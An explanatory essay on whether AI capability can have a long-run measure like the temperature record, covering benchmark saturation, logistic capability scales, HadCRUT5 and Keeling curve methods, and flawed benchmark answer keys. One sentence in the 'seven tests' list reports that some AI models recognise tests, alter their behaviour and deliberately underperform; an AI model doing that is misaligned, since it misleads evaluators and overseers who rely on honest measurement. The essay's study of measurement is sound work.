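# Measuring AI capability over the long run, compared with the temperature record

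## What does the temperature record give climate science that AI is said to lack?

Climate scientists track global warming with one quantity, the average temperature near the Earth's surface, in a series in degrees Celsius that starts in 1850. They usually express it as a temperature anomaly, the difference between the measured temperature and the average for the same place and season over a reference period. A companion record, the Keeling curve, shows the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, in parts per million since 1958.

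People who follow the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly relied on scores from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, likens benchmarks to standardised exams in which models solve mathematics problems, answer legal questions or summarise text. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that some saturate within months.

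Most of the models in question are large language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of it. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of the developer OpenAI, treats such a predictor as equivalent to a compressor, because a system that predicts a text well needs little extra information to reproduce it (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, which follows, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards successful answers or actions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. A measurement taken straight after pretraining therefore misses whatever reinforcement learning adds, while a benchmark normally tests the finished model.

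Every point in the temperature record describes the same planet. Frontier AI models are those among the most capable at a given date, so the group keeps changing, and each new point on a chart of the frontier may describe a different model, just as each new 100 metres world record may belong to a different runner.

### What people do with a long record

An observable is a quantity that people can measure repeatedly, with the result meaning the same thing each time. Its simplest use is to calculate a rate of change over one period and compare it with the rate over another. A benchmark that lasts two years gives a rate for those two years, but its successor gives a rate in different units, so the two can't be compared directly. Technology has had at least one longer series, based on counting the components on a computer chip, which people could do in 2010 as well as in 1970. Gordon Moore, a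 cofounder of Intel, observed that the density of these components doubled at regular intervals, and according to The Star the pattern held for more than 50 years.

A long record also lets people check old forecasts. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty*, an opinion essay on climate politics, starts the modern period of climate science in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified before the United States Senate. Hansen's group had compiled some of the first long global temperature series and built models that linked rising temperature to carbon dioxide. Anyone can compare a projection from such a model with later thermometer readings, because a degree is the same size now as in 1988. People can check forecasts of AI capability this way only if the units keep their meaning too. Ho and colleagues projected that the best models would score about 4.4 by October 2028 on a scale they devised,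 on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 2.65. To check that projection in 2028, a reader will need to know what a score of 4.4 meant in 2025.

Climate measurements also let people set limits. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to a target of two degrees of warming above pre-industrial levels, and to pursue 1.5. Campaigners had earlier adopted a ceiling of 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Asterisk objects that no physical threshold lies at any of these values, and traces the two-degree figure to a thought experiment by the economist William Nordhaus in 1975. The objection is fair, since a unit can't determine which limit is right. But it does let people who disagree about the number write one down and check whether the world has passed it.

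AI developers have begun to look for something similar. In November 2026 Pachocki argued for a shared metric based on pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text. Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, summarises the idea as a commitment by each company not to cross an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone.

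Ajeya Cotra's comparison between AI and climate science in Planned Obsolescence covers more than measured series. She argues that researchers will almost certainly fail to build evidence about AI risks as robust as the evidence that greenhouse gases cause climate change. The chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything close to a consensus, and Cotra thinks AI is changing too fast for such a slow process. She still sees a chance of enough agreement to motivate serious technical standards in time.

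One of her examples shows how hard it can be to repeat a measurement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial which found that software developers using early-2025 AI tools worked 19% more slowly. When her colleagues tested late-2025 tools, the design broke down because participants left or changed what they worked on, for fear of being assigned to the group without AI. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 20%, The Star reports, but the two figures are hard to compare because the participants had changed.

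### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The type of scale a number is on determines which arithmetic makes sense. An ordinal scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. In Celsius, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so it also makes sense to say that four kilograms of flour is twice as much as two.

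As a count of correct answers, a benchmark score is on a ratio scale. But most people want to know about the ability behind the count, and for that purpose a higher score may show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

The difference between a ranking and an interval scale matters most for claims about speed. Suppose three models, released a year apart, rank A, B, C from least to most capable. That ranking fits abilities of 1, 2 and 3, which would be steady progress, but it equally fits 1, 2 and 5, which would be acceleration. A claim that AI is speeding up therefore needs at least an interval scale.

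### Latent ability and the logistic curve

The standard way to get from scores towards such a scale comes from educational testing. It treats ability as latent, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from test scores. Epoch AI compares the idea to a chess player's Elo rating, a single number calculated from wins and losses. Each model gets a number for capability, and each benchmark gets a number for difficulty on the same scale.

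A formula then has to connect an ability without fixed bounds to a score that must lie between 0 and 100%. Ho and colleagues use the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the tasks on the benchmark differ in difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the curve gives these values:

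| Capability minus difficulty | Score |
|---|---|
| −4 | 2% |
| −2 | 12% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |

One unit of capability raises a model's score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the curve and by about 3 at the top. Going from 50 to 51% takes 0.04 units of capability, while going from 98 to 99% takes 0.70, more than seventeen times as much. A few faulty questions can therefore badly distort a capability estimate near the top, though they barely affect one in the middle. A steeper slope narrows the useful range further. At a slope of 2, one unit raises the score from 50 to 88%.

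Scores on real benchmarks don't always range from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%.

The formula doesn't fix the scale's zero or the size of its unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching them all while shrinking the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, giving a benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This is harmless, since Celsius also has a conventional zero and unit. The choice of a logistic curve is more serious, because other S-shaped curves could fit much the same scores while spacing the models differently. Benchmark scores do follow a rough S over time and with growing computing power, which is a reason to choose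 the logistic, but the scale's equal steps still come partly from that assumption. Using a single number is another assumption, which Ho and colleagues adopt for simplicity while saying that one figure cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities.

### Seven tests of a long-run observable

Thermometer readings can form a 170-year record because several conditions hold at once. Any proposed measure of AI can be tested against the same conditions.

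1. The quantity has a definition apart from the instrument. A column of mercury and a platinum wire respond to heat in different ways, yet both give readings of temperature, and temperature would survive the disappearance of either. For AI, one has to ask whether "capability" names anything beyond high scores on the benchmarks that happen to exist.

2. A unit means the same at every level. Percentage points fail if the logistic curve is even roughly right, which is why researchers convert them into something else. The converted unit has to pass in its own right.

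3. Successive instruments overlap, so that researchers can join their records. A weather station can run a new thermometer beside the old one and work out the offset. The counterpart in AI is a model that has taken both the old test and the new one, and it needs an informative score on each. In Epoch AI's data the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and 1% on a mock competition paper called OTIS Mock AIME. It sits on a flat part of both curves, so by itself it makes a weak link.

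4. The scale has no ceiling in the range of interest, and no floor there either. Ho and colleagues point out that the first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, though GPT-2 was much the more capable.

5. Measuring does not change the thing measured. Reading a thermometer leaves the climate as it was. Some AI models can recognise a test and may alter their behaviour, and some have shown that they can deliberately underperform, according to The Star. Developers respond to measurement too. The writer Derek Thompson cites Goodhart's law in this connection: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

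6. Independent groups get the same answer. This requires agreement on procedure as well as honest work. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 78% on the mock competition paper with a large allowance for reasoning and at 36% without it, so two careful laboratories could publish very different scores for one model. Training loss has a similar difficulty. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average error per piece. If two models make the same total error of 12 on a passage, and one divides the passage into 10 pieces and the other into 15, their averages are 1.2 and 0.8.

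7. The reading bears on what people care about. Temperature itself passes unevenly. By Asterisk's account, the UN's climate panel has found heat waves and heavy rain growing measurably more intense, but no major worldwide shift in hurricanes, droughts, floods or wildfires. An AI measure can be exact and still remote from jobs, scientific discovery or danger. METR's best-known chart covers tasks in programming and AI research, and The Star describes investors and company heads reading the future of whole economies into it.

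## How is the temperature record made, and how stable is it?

Several groups of scientists estimate the planet's temperature from readings at weather stations, on ships and on buoys. The UK's Met Office and the University of East Anglia produce one of the longest-running estimates, HadCRUT, now in its fifth version. *An Updated Assessment of Near-Surface Temperature Change From 1850* (Morice, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) explains the steps used to build HadCRUT5, and other groups that work from thermometer readings follow broadly similar ones.

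### From readings to a global mean

The first step is to convert temperature readings into anomalies, which are differences from the local average over a reference period. The HadCRUT group uses 1961–1990. Suppose a valley station normally averages 15 °C in July and a mountain station 5 °C, and one year both are a degree warmer than usual. The average of the two readings is 11 °C. If the valley station then closes, the average falls to 6 °C even though the weather hasn't changed. The anomaly is +1 °C at both stations, so the average anomaly stays at +1 °C if either one closes.

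Anomalies also stay similar over longer distances than temperatures do. A mountain is nearly always colder than the valley below it, but a month that is unusually warm in one tends to be unusually warm in the other, so a few stations can represent a wide area.

The group then sorts the land anomalies into boxes of 5 degrees of latitude by 5 degrees of longitude, about 560 km on a side at the equator, and averages the stations within each box. Without this step, Europe, with its many stations, would outweigh most of Africa. Between the fourth and fifth versions of HadCRUT, the number of usable land stations grew from 4,842 to 7,983, but the number of land boxes with data grew by only 9%, because most of the new stations were in regions that already had stations. The additions barely changed the global average since 1850.

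At sea, the record uses water temperature near the surface. Air temperature would match the land readings better, but Morice and colleagues point out that air temperature observations at sea have been declining in number and that the daytime ones contain large errors, while drifting buoys supply many water temperature readings. Air and water temperatures should move together over long periods. In climate models, though, the air over the sea warms slightly faster than the water, so comparing a model with the record requires the same blend of air and water temperatures in both.

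Many boxes contain both land and sea, and for these the group takes a weighted average:

T = f × T(land) + (1 − f) × T(sea)

Here f is the share of the box that is land. In a box that is 30% land, with anomalies of +1.2 °C on land and +0.6 °C at sea, the combined anomaly is 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.78 °C. The group gives land a weight of at least 25% in any box with a station, because island stations would otherwise count for almost nothing. In the version of HadCRUT5 that fills gaps, sea ice counts as land, so that the estimate there comes from air temperature.

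Some boxes have no readings. HadCRUT4 left them out of the average, which amounts to assuming that they warmed as much as everywhere else, but the Arctic has warmed much faster. HadCRUT5 comes in two versions, one that keeps the gaps and one that fills many of them using Gaussian process regression. This statistical method estimates an empty box from the boxes that have readings, giving more weight to those nearby and to those with smaller errors. The influence of a reading fades over a characteristic distance of 1,300 km. The group leaves a box empty if the surrounding readings give too little information to estimate it. With this method, coverage first reaches 90% of the globe in the 1900s, dips during both world wars, and passes 97% in the 1960s, after countries had set up permanent stations in Antarctica.

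The group averages each hemisphere separately and gives the two equal weight in the global mean, so the better-measured north doesn't dominate. It runs the whole calculation 200 times, varying the uncertain corrections within plausible limits each time. Most of the stated uncertainty comes from the spread of the 200 results.

### Removing a false jump

Subtracting a station's own average removes any constant difference between that station and others. It doesn't remove a difference that appears partway through the record. If a station moves from a town centre to a cooler airfield, its readings drop at once, and the drop looks like a change of climate. Climatologists look for such jumps by comparing the station with its neighbours. In this invented example, the station moves between years 3 and 4, and all figures are annual averages in °C:

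| Year | Station | Average of neighbours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 11.5 | 0.2 |

Taken alone, the station appears to cool by 0.53 °C between the first three years and the last three, while its neighbours warm by 0.27 °C. The difference column shows that the station used to be 1.0 °C warmer than its neighbours and is now only 0.2 °C warmer, so the move lowered its readings by 0.8 °C. Subtracting 0.8 °C from the first three years gives 11.2, 11.5 and 11.1 °C, and the adjusted record warms by 0.27 °C, the same as the neighbours.

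This method works without knowing the true temperature at either site, as long as the neighbouring stations keep measuring in the same unit throughout the move. Real differences are noisier than these, so the estimated jump has its own error, which the 200 versions of HadCRUT5 include. The method fails if the neighbouring stations all change in the same way at the same time, as could happen when a national weather service replaces every thermometer shelter in the country.

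### How closely the datasets agree

Besides HadCRUT5, the best-known records come from NASA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and Berkeley Earth, a nonprofit research group. The four records differ most in how they correct station data and fill gaps. HadCRUT5 mostly uses corrections that national weather services have already made, while NOAA and Berkeley Earth correct their station data with automated procedures. NASA fills gaps on land from stations within 1,200 km, and NOAA uses large-scale temperature patterns.

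Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, compared eight datasets for 2025, including two that use weather models to combine many kinds of observation (Copernicus ERA5 and Japan's JRA-3Q). The figures are degrees Celsius above the average for 1850–1900, the usual stand-in for pre-industrial conditions:

| Dataset | As each group reported it | With a common baseline |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA GlobalTemp | 1.33 | 1.41 |
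| NASA GISTEMP | 1.39 | 1.45 |
| China-MST | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| HadCRUT5 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| Berkeley Earth | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| JRA-3Q | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Copernicus ERA5 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| DCENT | 1.53 | 1.44 |

The reported values for 2025 span 0.20 °C. For the last column, Hausfather gave every dataset the same estimate of warming between 1850–1900 and 1981–2010, the average from the five datasets that reach back to 1850. This reduces the span to 0.08 °C. So more than half of the disagreement about 2025 comes from disagreement about the nineteenth century, when readings were sparse and results depended more on how each group filled the gaps.

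In the published HadCRUT5 series, the 95% range is about ±0.17 °C for 1850 and about ±0.03 °C for recent years, when both are expressed relative to 1961–1990. When a recent year is measured from 1850–1900 instead, it takes on the uncertainty of that early period too, so its range is wider. The Climatic Research Unit at East Anglia gives a range of 1.32 to 1.49 °C for 2025. Precision has not improved steadily. Morice and colleagues found that their 200 versions of the record spread about as widely in the 1940s as before the 1870s. The early spread comes mainly from a lack of readings, and the 1940s spread mainly from doubt about how ships were taking them.

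The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, combines the datasets into one official figure. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) puts 2025 at 1.43 ± 0.13 °C above the 1850–1900 average, the second or third warmest year on record. WMO's first estimate, in January 2026, was 1.44 °C and used eight datasets, while the later one used nine, according to Argus Media's *WMO says 2025 was 1.43°C above pre-industrial era* (2026). The margin is wide enough that 2025 may have exceeded 1.5 °C, the more ambitious limit in the Paris agreement, so even with a shared unit, governments can't always tell whether a year crossed a limit. The average for January to September 2026 was about 1.47 °C, according to WMO's *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026), though a part-year figure isn't comparable with a full year.

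The agreement should give somewhat less reassurance than eight fully independent measurements would. Morice and colleagues note that NASA and NOAA use the same archive of land stations and the same estimates of sea temperature. An error in what the groups share will appear in all their results, and several such errors have come from the sea temperatures.

### Errors in the ship record

For much of the record, sailors measured sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. Water in a canvas bucket cools by evaporation while it stands on deck, so these readings tend to be too low. Many ships later measured the water they drew in to cool their engines. That water picks up heat in the engine room, so those readings tend to be too high. When the mix of methods changes, the recorded temperature can change even if the sea's temperature doesn't.

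In another invented example, the sea stays at 15.0 °C, while engine intakes give 15.2 °C and buckets give 14.6 °C. If 80% of readings come from intakes and the rest from buckets, the average is 15.08 °C. If the intake share then falls to 30%, the average is 14.78 °C, and the sea appears to have cooled by 0.3 °C.

Thompson, Kennedy and colleagues (2008), in *A large discontinuity in the mid-twentieth century in observed global-mean surface temperature*, identified an abrupt drop of about 0.3 °C in the global average in 1945, at the end of the Second World War. During the war, most sea temperature readings came from American ships, which mainly used engine intakes. Afterwards, a much larger share came from British ships, which mainly used uninsulated buckets. Researchers had attributed the weak mid-century cooling to physical causes such as sulphate pollution, but part of it came from the change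 in ships. Thompson and colleagues expected a correction to alter the shape of the record in those decades but not the warming over the century as a whole.

Climatologists now correct the bucket readings with a physical model of how a bucket loses heat. They also compare ship readings from the 1940s on with oceanographers' measurements, and from the early 1990s on with drifting buoys as well. From these comparisons they found that engine-room readings ran warm in the 1960s and that the excess gradually shrank afterwards, which hid some of the real warming.

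A further fault came to light only in 2024. In *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024) estimated the global temperature twice, once from land readings alone and once from ocean readings alone. The two estimates agreed for most of the record, but between 1900 and 1930 the ocean-based one was colder by 0.26 °C on average. Other evidence did not support the colder estimate, and the team attributes the gap to bucket readings that earlier corrections had missed. According to Nature Asia's summary, correcting it would make the warming of the early twentieth century more gradual but would not change the total since the mid-nineteenth century.

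An error of 0.26 °C is large compared with total warming of about 1.4 °C, yet it remained for more than a decade after the 1945 jump was discovered, while researchers were closely studying bucket measurements. Comparing global datasets with each other was a poor way to find the error because they used data from mostly the same ships. Researchers found it by comparing land and sea temperature measurements, whose errors have different causes.

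The move from HadCRUT4 to HadCRUT5 in 2020 raised the estimate of warming by 0.16 °C, or nearly a fifth. The Met Office's *Global climate data set update reveals greater warming* reports that 2010–2018 was 1.07 ± 0.11 °C warmer than 1850–1900, compared with 0.91 °C in the previous version. Better corrections to ship measurements and the filling of gaps in the Arctic account for most of the difference. In the twenty-first century, the gap-filled HadCRUT5 series lies above HadCRUT4's 95% range, so that range was too narrow. Morice and colleagues accept that groups make different statistical assumptions, and that the error estimate of any one method may not cover the differences among them.

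Still, HadCRUT4 had shown less warming than the other datasets, and the revision brought it closer to them. Corrections don't always increase the estimated warming. The combined adjustments to sea temperatures reduce the estimated warming since 1850 compared with the raw readings.

### The objection that there is no global temperature

In *Does a Global Temperature Exist?*, Essex, McKitrick and Andresen (2007) argue that the Earth has no physically meaningful global temperature. In thermodynamics, temperature is defined for a body in equilibrium, where heat has stopped flowing between the parts, and the Earth is never in that state. Temperatures also can't be added up the way masses and energies can. For example, a kilogram of water at 20 °C and a kilogram of iron at 80 °C have an average temperature of 50 °C, but if someone drops the iron into the water, both end up near 26 °C, because water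 needs far more heat than iron to warm by a degree.

If physics doesn't pick out one way to average, Essex and colleagues continue, then infinitely many are available and they can disagree even about whether the world is warming. Their examples include a family of averages with this formula:

M(r) = [(x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x_N^r) / N]^(1/r)

Setting r to 1 gives the ordinary average. Setting it to 4 gives more weight to hot places, which has some physical appeal because the heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Imagine a planet with two regions, at 280 and 300 kelvin (about 7 and 27 °C). The cold region warms by 5.1 degrees and the hot one cools by 4.9. The ordinary average rises by 0.1 degrees, from 290.0 to 290.1, while the average with r = 4 falls by about 0.3, from 290.5 to 290.2.

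The paper drew sharp replies. *Once more dear Prof. Keller* (2007), an open letter on a blog, called for its withdrawal and accused its authors of ignoring the nature of their own data. But the paper's premise is correct, and climatologists can accept it. The global mean is an index, a number calculated from many local temperatures by a stated rule. It need not be the temperature of any single body, just as a country's average income need not be anyone's income.

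The claim about opposite trends is weaker than it looks, because my two-region planet produced them only when one half cooled by almost five degrees. If every place warms, every average in the family rises, and when nearly every place warms, it is hard to find a sensible average that falls. On the long-term maps in HadCRUT5, Morice and colleagues point out one area of lasting cooling, south of Greenland and Iceland. The choice of average therefore affects the amount of warming in the record much more than whether the record shows warming at all.

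Oceanographers also track the heat stored in the sea, which avoids the objection because energy does add up. Hausfather says about 93% of the extra heat goes into the sea. The heat stored there has risen by around 500 zettajoules (a zettajoule is a billion trillion joules) since the 1940s, including about 23 in 2025. He considers it a much better measure of climate change than surface temperature, in part because it varies less from year to year. But its record is shorter, and surface temperature remains the central measure partly because people were already recording it in 1850.

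The temperature index needs a sound unit of measurement. Each local reading is a temperature in the full physical sense, a concept that took physicists a long time to define. A dispute about the average therefore doesn't call the readings into question, and anyone can use them to calculate a different average.

### The Keeling curve

The record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa involves much less averaging than the temperature record. It gives the gas's mole fraction, the number of carbon dioxide molecules in every million molecules of dry air. When Morgan and Keeling at Scripps wrote *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* in May 2025, the latest value was 427.6 parts per million. Because the unit is a ratio of molecules, the thin air at the observatory, 3,394 metres above sea level, doesn't distort the measurement.

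Charles David Keeling chose Mauna Loa for its isolation. Earlier measurements of carbon dioxide had varied so much with place and time that they couldn't represent the whole globe, so he looked for air far from cities and factories (Viste, 2026, *Counting his years in CO2*). Despite several interruptions, the measurements at Mauna Loa show that the concentration has risen from about 315 to more than 420 parts per million since 1958 (Kalau, 2026, *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*).

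A funding shortage in 1963 led to one of the early interruptions. Measurements stopped for about three months in early 1964, until support from the National Science Foundation allowed them to resume. Keeling's son Ralph, who now runs the Scripps Institution of Oceanography's programme, told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) that he saw no similar fallback in 2025, because the foundation, NASA and NOAA all faced cuts at once. In March of that year, Civil Beat (2025) reported that the NOAA office in Hilo that supports the sampling was on a list for possible lease cancellation. Eos reported that a budget document the Trump administration released on 30 June proposed ending funding for NOAA's climate research and closing its climate laboratories.

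The longest recent disruption began on 28 November 2022, when Mauna Loa erupted and lava buried about 1.8 km of the observatory's access road and destroyed the power lines. Ten days later, according to Big Island Video News' *Mauna Loa Observatory road restored 3 years after lava flow* (2026), NOAA staff and the University of Hawaii had two carbon dioxide systems working on Maunakea, a dormant volcano nearby. Big Island Video News' *Hawaii Volcano Updates* reported that the temporary analyser stopped sending data the following March. In mid-2023, solar panels and batteries restored enough power at Mauna Loa for about a third of the observatory's measurements, including the NOAA and Scripps carbon dioxide series.

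A temporary road reopened the Mauna Loa site on 26 March 2026, and 62 of the site's 91 daily measurement programmes were running by May. NOAA plans a new 40-metre sampling tower and a renovated main building, but its *Mauna Loa Baseline Observatory* gives no date for the return of mains power.

Reference gases allow a carbon dioxide series to continue when measurements move from one mountain to another. An analyser's response drifts, so operators regularly feed it air from cylinders with a known carbon dioxide content and correct its readings to match. They check those cylinders, through intermediate steps, against a small set of primary standards at a central laboratory that NOAA runs for the WMO. The laboratory determines how much carbon dioxide the primary standards contain by extracting the gas from a sample of their air and measuring its pressure at a known volume and temperature. Readings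 from instruments on Maunakea and Mauna Loa calibrated against the same chain of cylinders are on the same scale, so operators need to allow only for the real difference in air between the two sites.

Calibration standards can be wrong. NOAA's laboratory found that a small amount of carbon dioxide had been escaping into the materials of its measuring apparatus, and that a correction for the behaviour of the gas contained an error. It fixed both and replaced its X2007 scale with X2019, which gives values about 0.18 parts per million higher at a concentration of 400, roughly the amount that carbon dioxide now rises in a month. NOAA then recalculated its older measurements on the new scale so that the correction wouldn't look like a sudden rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide.

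HadCRUT5 revised temperature values for years long past. Published figures for years such as 1910 or 1945 are therefore not final, and more of them will probably change. The record is still stable because the degree and the part per million stay fixed while scientists correct the estimates, and because scientists have kept the old readings to correct.

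## Why does an AI benchmark stop being informative within a few years?

The logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how long a benchmark takes to saturate. Rearranged to give a model's capability C in terms of its score s, the formula is:

C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

As before, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α the slope. The term ln(s / (1 − s)), known as the log-odds, is −2.20 at a score of 10% and +2.20 at 90%. To climb from 10% to 90%, models therefore have to gain 4.39/α units of capability. If the best models gain g units a year, the climb takes:

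T = 4.39 / (α × g) years

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite scale that places models and benchmarks on one axis, had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 would be useful for 4.39 / (0.15 × 14), or about 2.1 years.

Real scores imply similar slopes. In Epoch AI's data, LLaMA-7B, an early model, has an ECI of 96.0 and scored 11% on GSM8K, the school-level arithmetic test. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 122.2 and scored 90%. The log-odds rise by 4.29 over 26.2 ECI points, which gives a slope of 0.16 and a useful life of 1.9 years. On OTIS Mock AIME, the mock competition paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% with an ECI of 130.0 and GPT-5 scored 91% with an ECI of 149.6, which gives a slope of 0.25 and a useful life of 1.3 years. These estimates are crude because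 each uses only two models and individual models scatter widely around the curve, but both fall within the one to three years that Epoch AI has observed.

The product α × g is simply the yearly rise in log-odds, so anyone can calculate it from dated scores without an index.

### Five benchmarks and their scores

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.9% (2020) | 90.2% (2025) |
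| GPQA Diamond | 31% (June 2023) | 87% (July 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 44.7% (April 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the rise and decline of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from astronomy to international law. Guessing earns 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the usable range runs from about 25% to 93%. GPT-3 covered 28% of that range in 2020, and GPT-4 covered 90% of it by 2023. Since 2024, all frontier models have scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be random noise. AI companies no longer report MMLU scores. Harder successors include Humanity's Last Exam, which also covers many subjects.

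Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each condensed several weeks of research into a problem whose answer a computer can check. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The log-odds rose by about 5.7 a year, fast enough to go from 10% to 90% in nine months. Epoch AI normally scores models on 41 of the problems, so a score of 97.6% is one problem short of perfect.

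Scores on the Remote Labor Index still have room to rise. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. If the log-odds keep rising at the same rate, the best model will pass 90% around September 2027, though two data points are weak grounds for a forecast. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in Anthropic's comparison, so a model can come close to the top score on a very hard mathematics test and still fail most of these freelance jobs.

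### How many benchmarks have saturated

The most systematic count comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text-only benchmarks. They drew most candidates from developers' reports and widely cited papers. For each benchmark they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap, SE, and turned the result into an index:

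R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks it was 0.7 or higher, which the team calls high saturation, and on 14 of those it was at least 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference is not statistically significant. The true rate for older benchmarks may be higher, because the team included only benchmarks with reasonably current results, and people tend to stop running a test that no longer separates models.

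The figure of 29 depends heavily on the formula for the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large tests don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%. The √n rule gives a standard error of 9.7 percentage points and an index of 0.84, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an index of 0.02. When the team applied the usual formula to the real data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the count. The index also rates a benchmark as saturated when the top models have similar low scores, even though a better model could make such a benchmark useful again.

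### Wrong answers in the key

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied, including wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions and test material in training data. Errors in the key lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, and the people who run the test may not know by how much.

Epoch AI underestimated the errors in FrontierMath. When it published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. OpenAI then found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI used two AI models to search for suspect problems, and mathematicians checked the results. The resulting update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch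 AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

If all 19 of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4. The true maximum was probably higher, since not every error has that effect. The 5% of July 2025 and the 97.6% of September 2026 come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the organisation also changed the testing conditions in November 2025, giving models ten times as much text to work with per problem after noticing that they increasingly ran out.

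Better models still account for much of the rise. On the corrected version alone, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. But a chart of the whole series would show a change of instrument along with the change in ability, as the ship record did in 1945.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can repair real faults in 12 open-source software projects written in Python. The model gets a description of the fault and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check its repair. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable test.

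Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an investigation into whether the slow progress was due to the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required repairs to be written in a particular way, and others covered features that the description never mentioned. One test checks for a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a working repair that uses another name fails.

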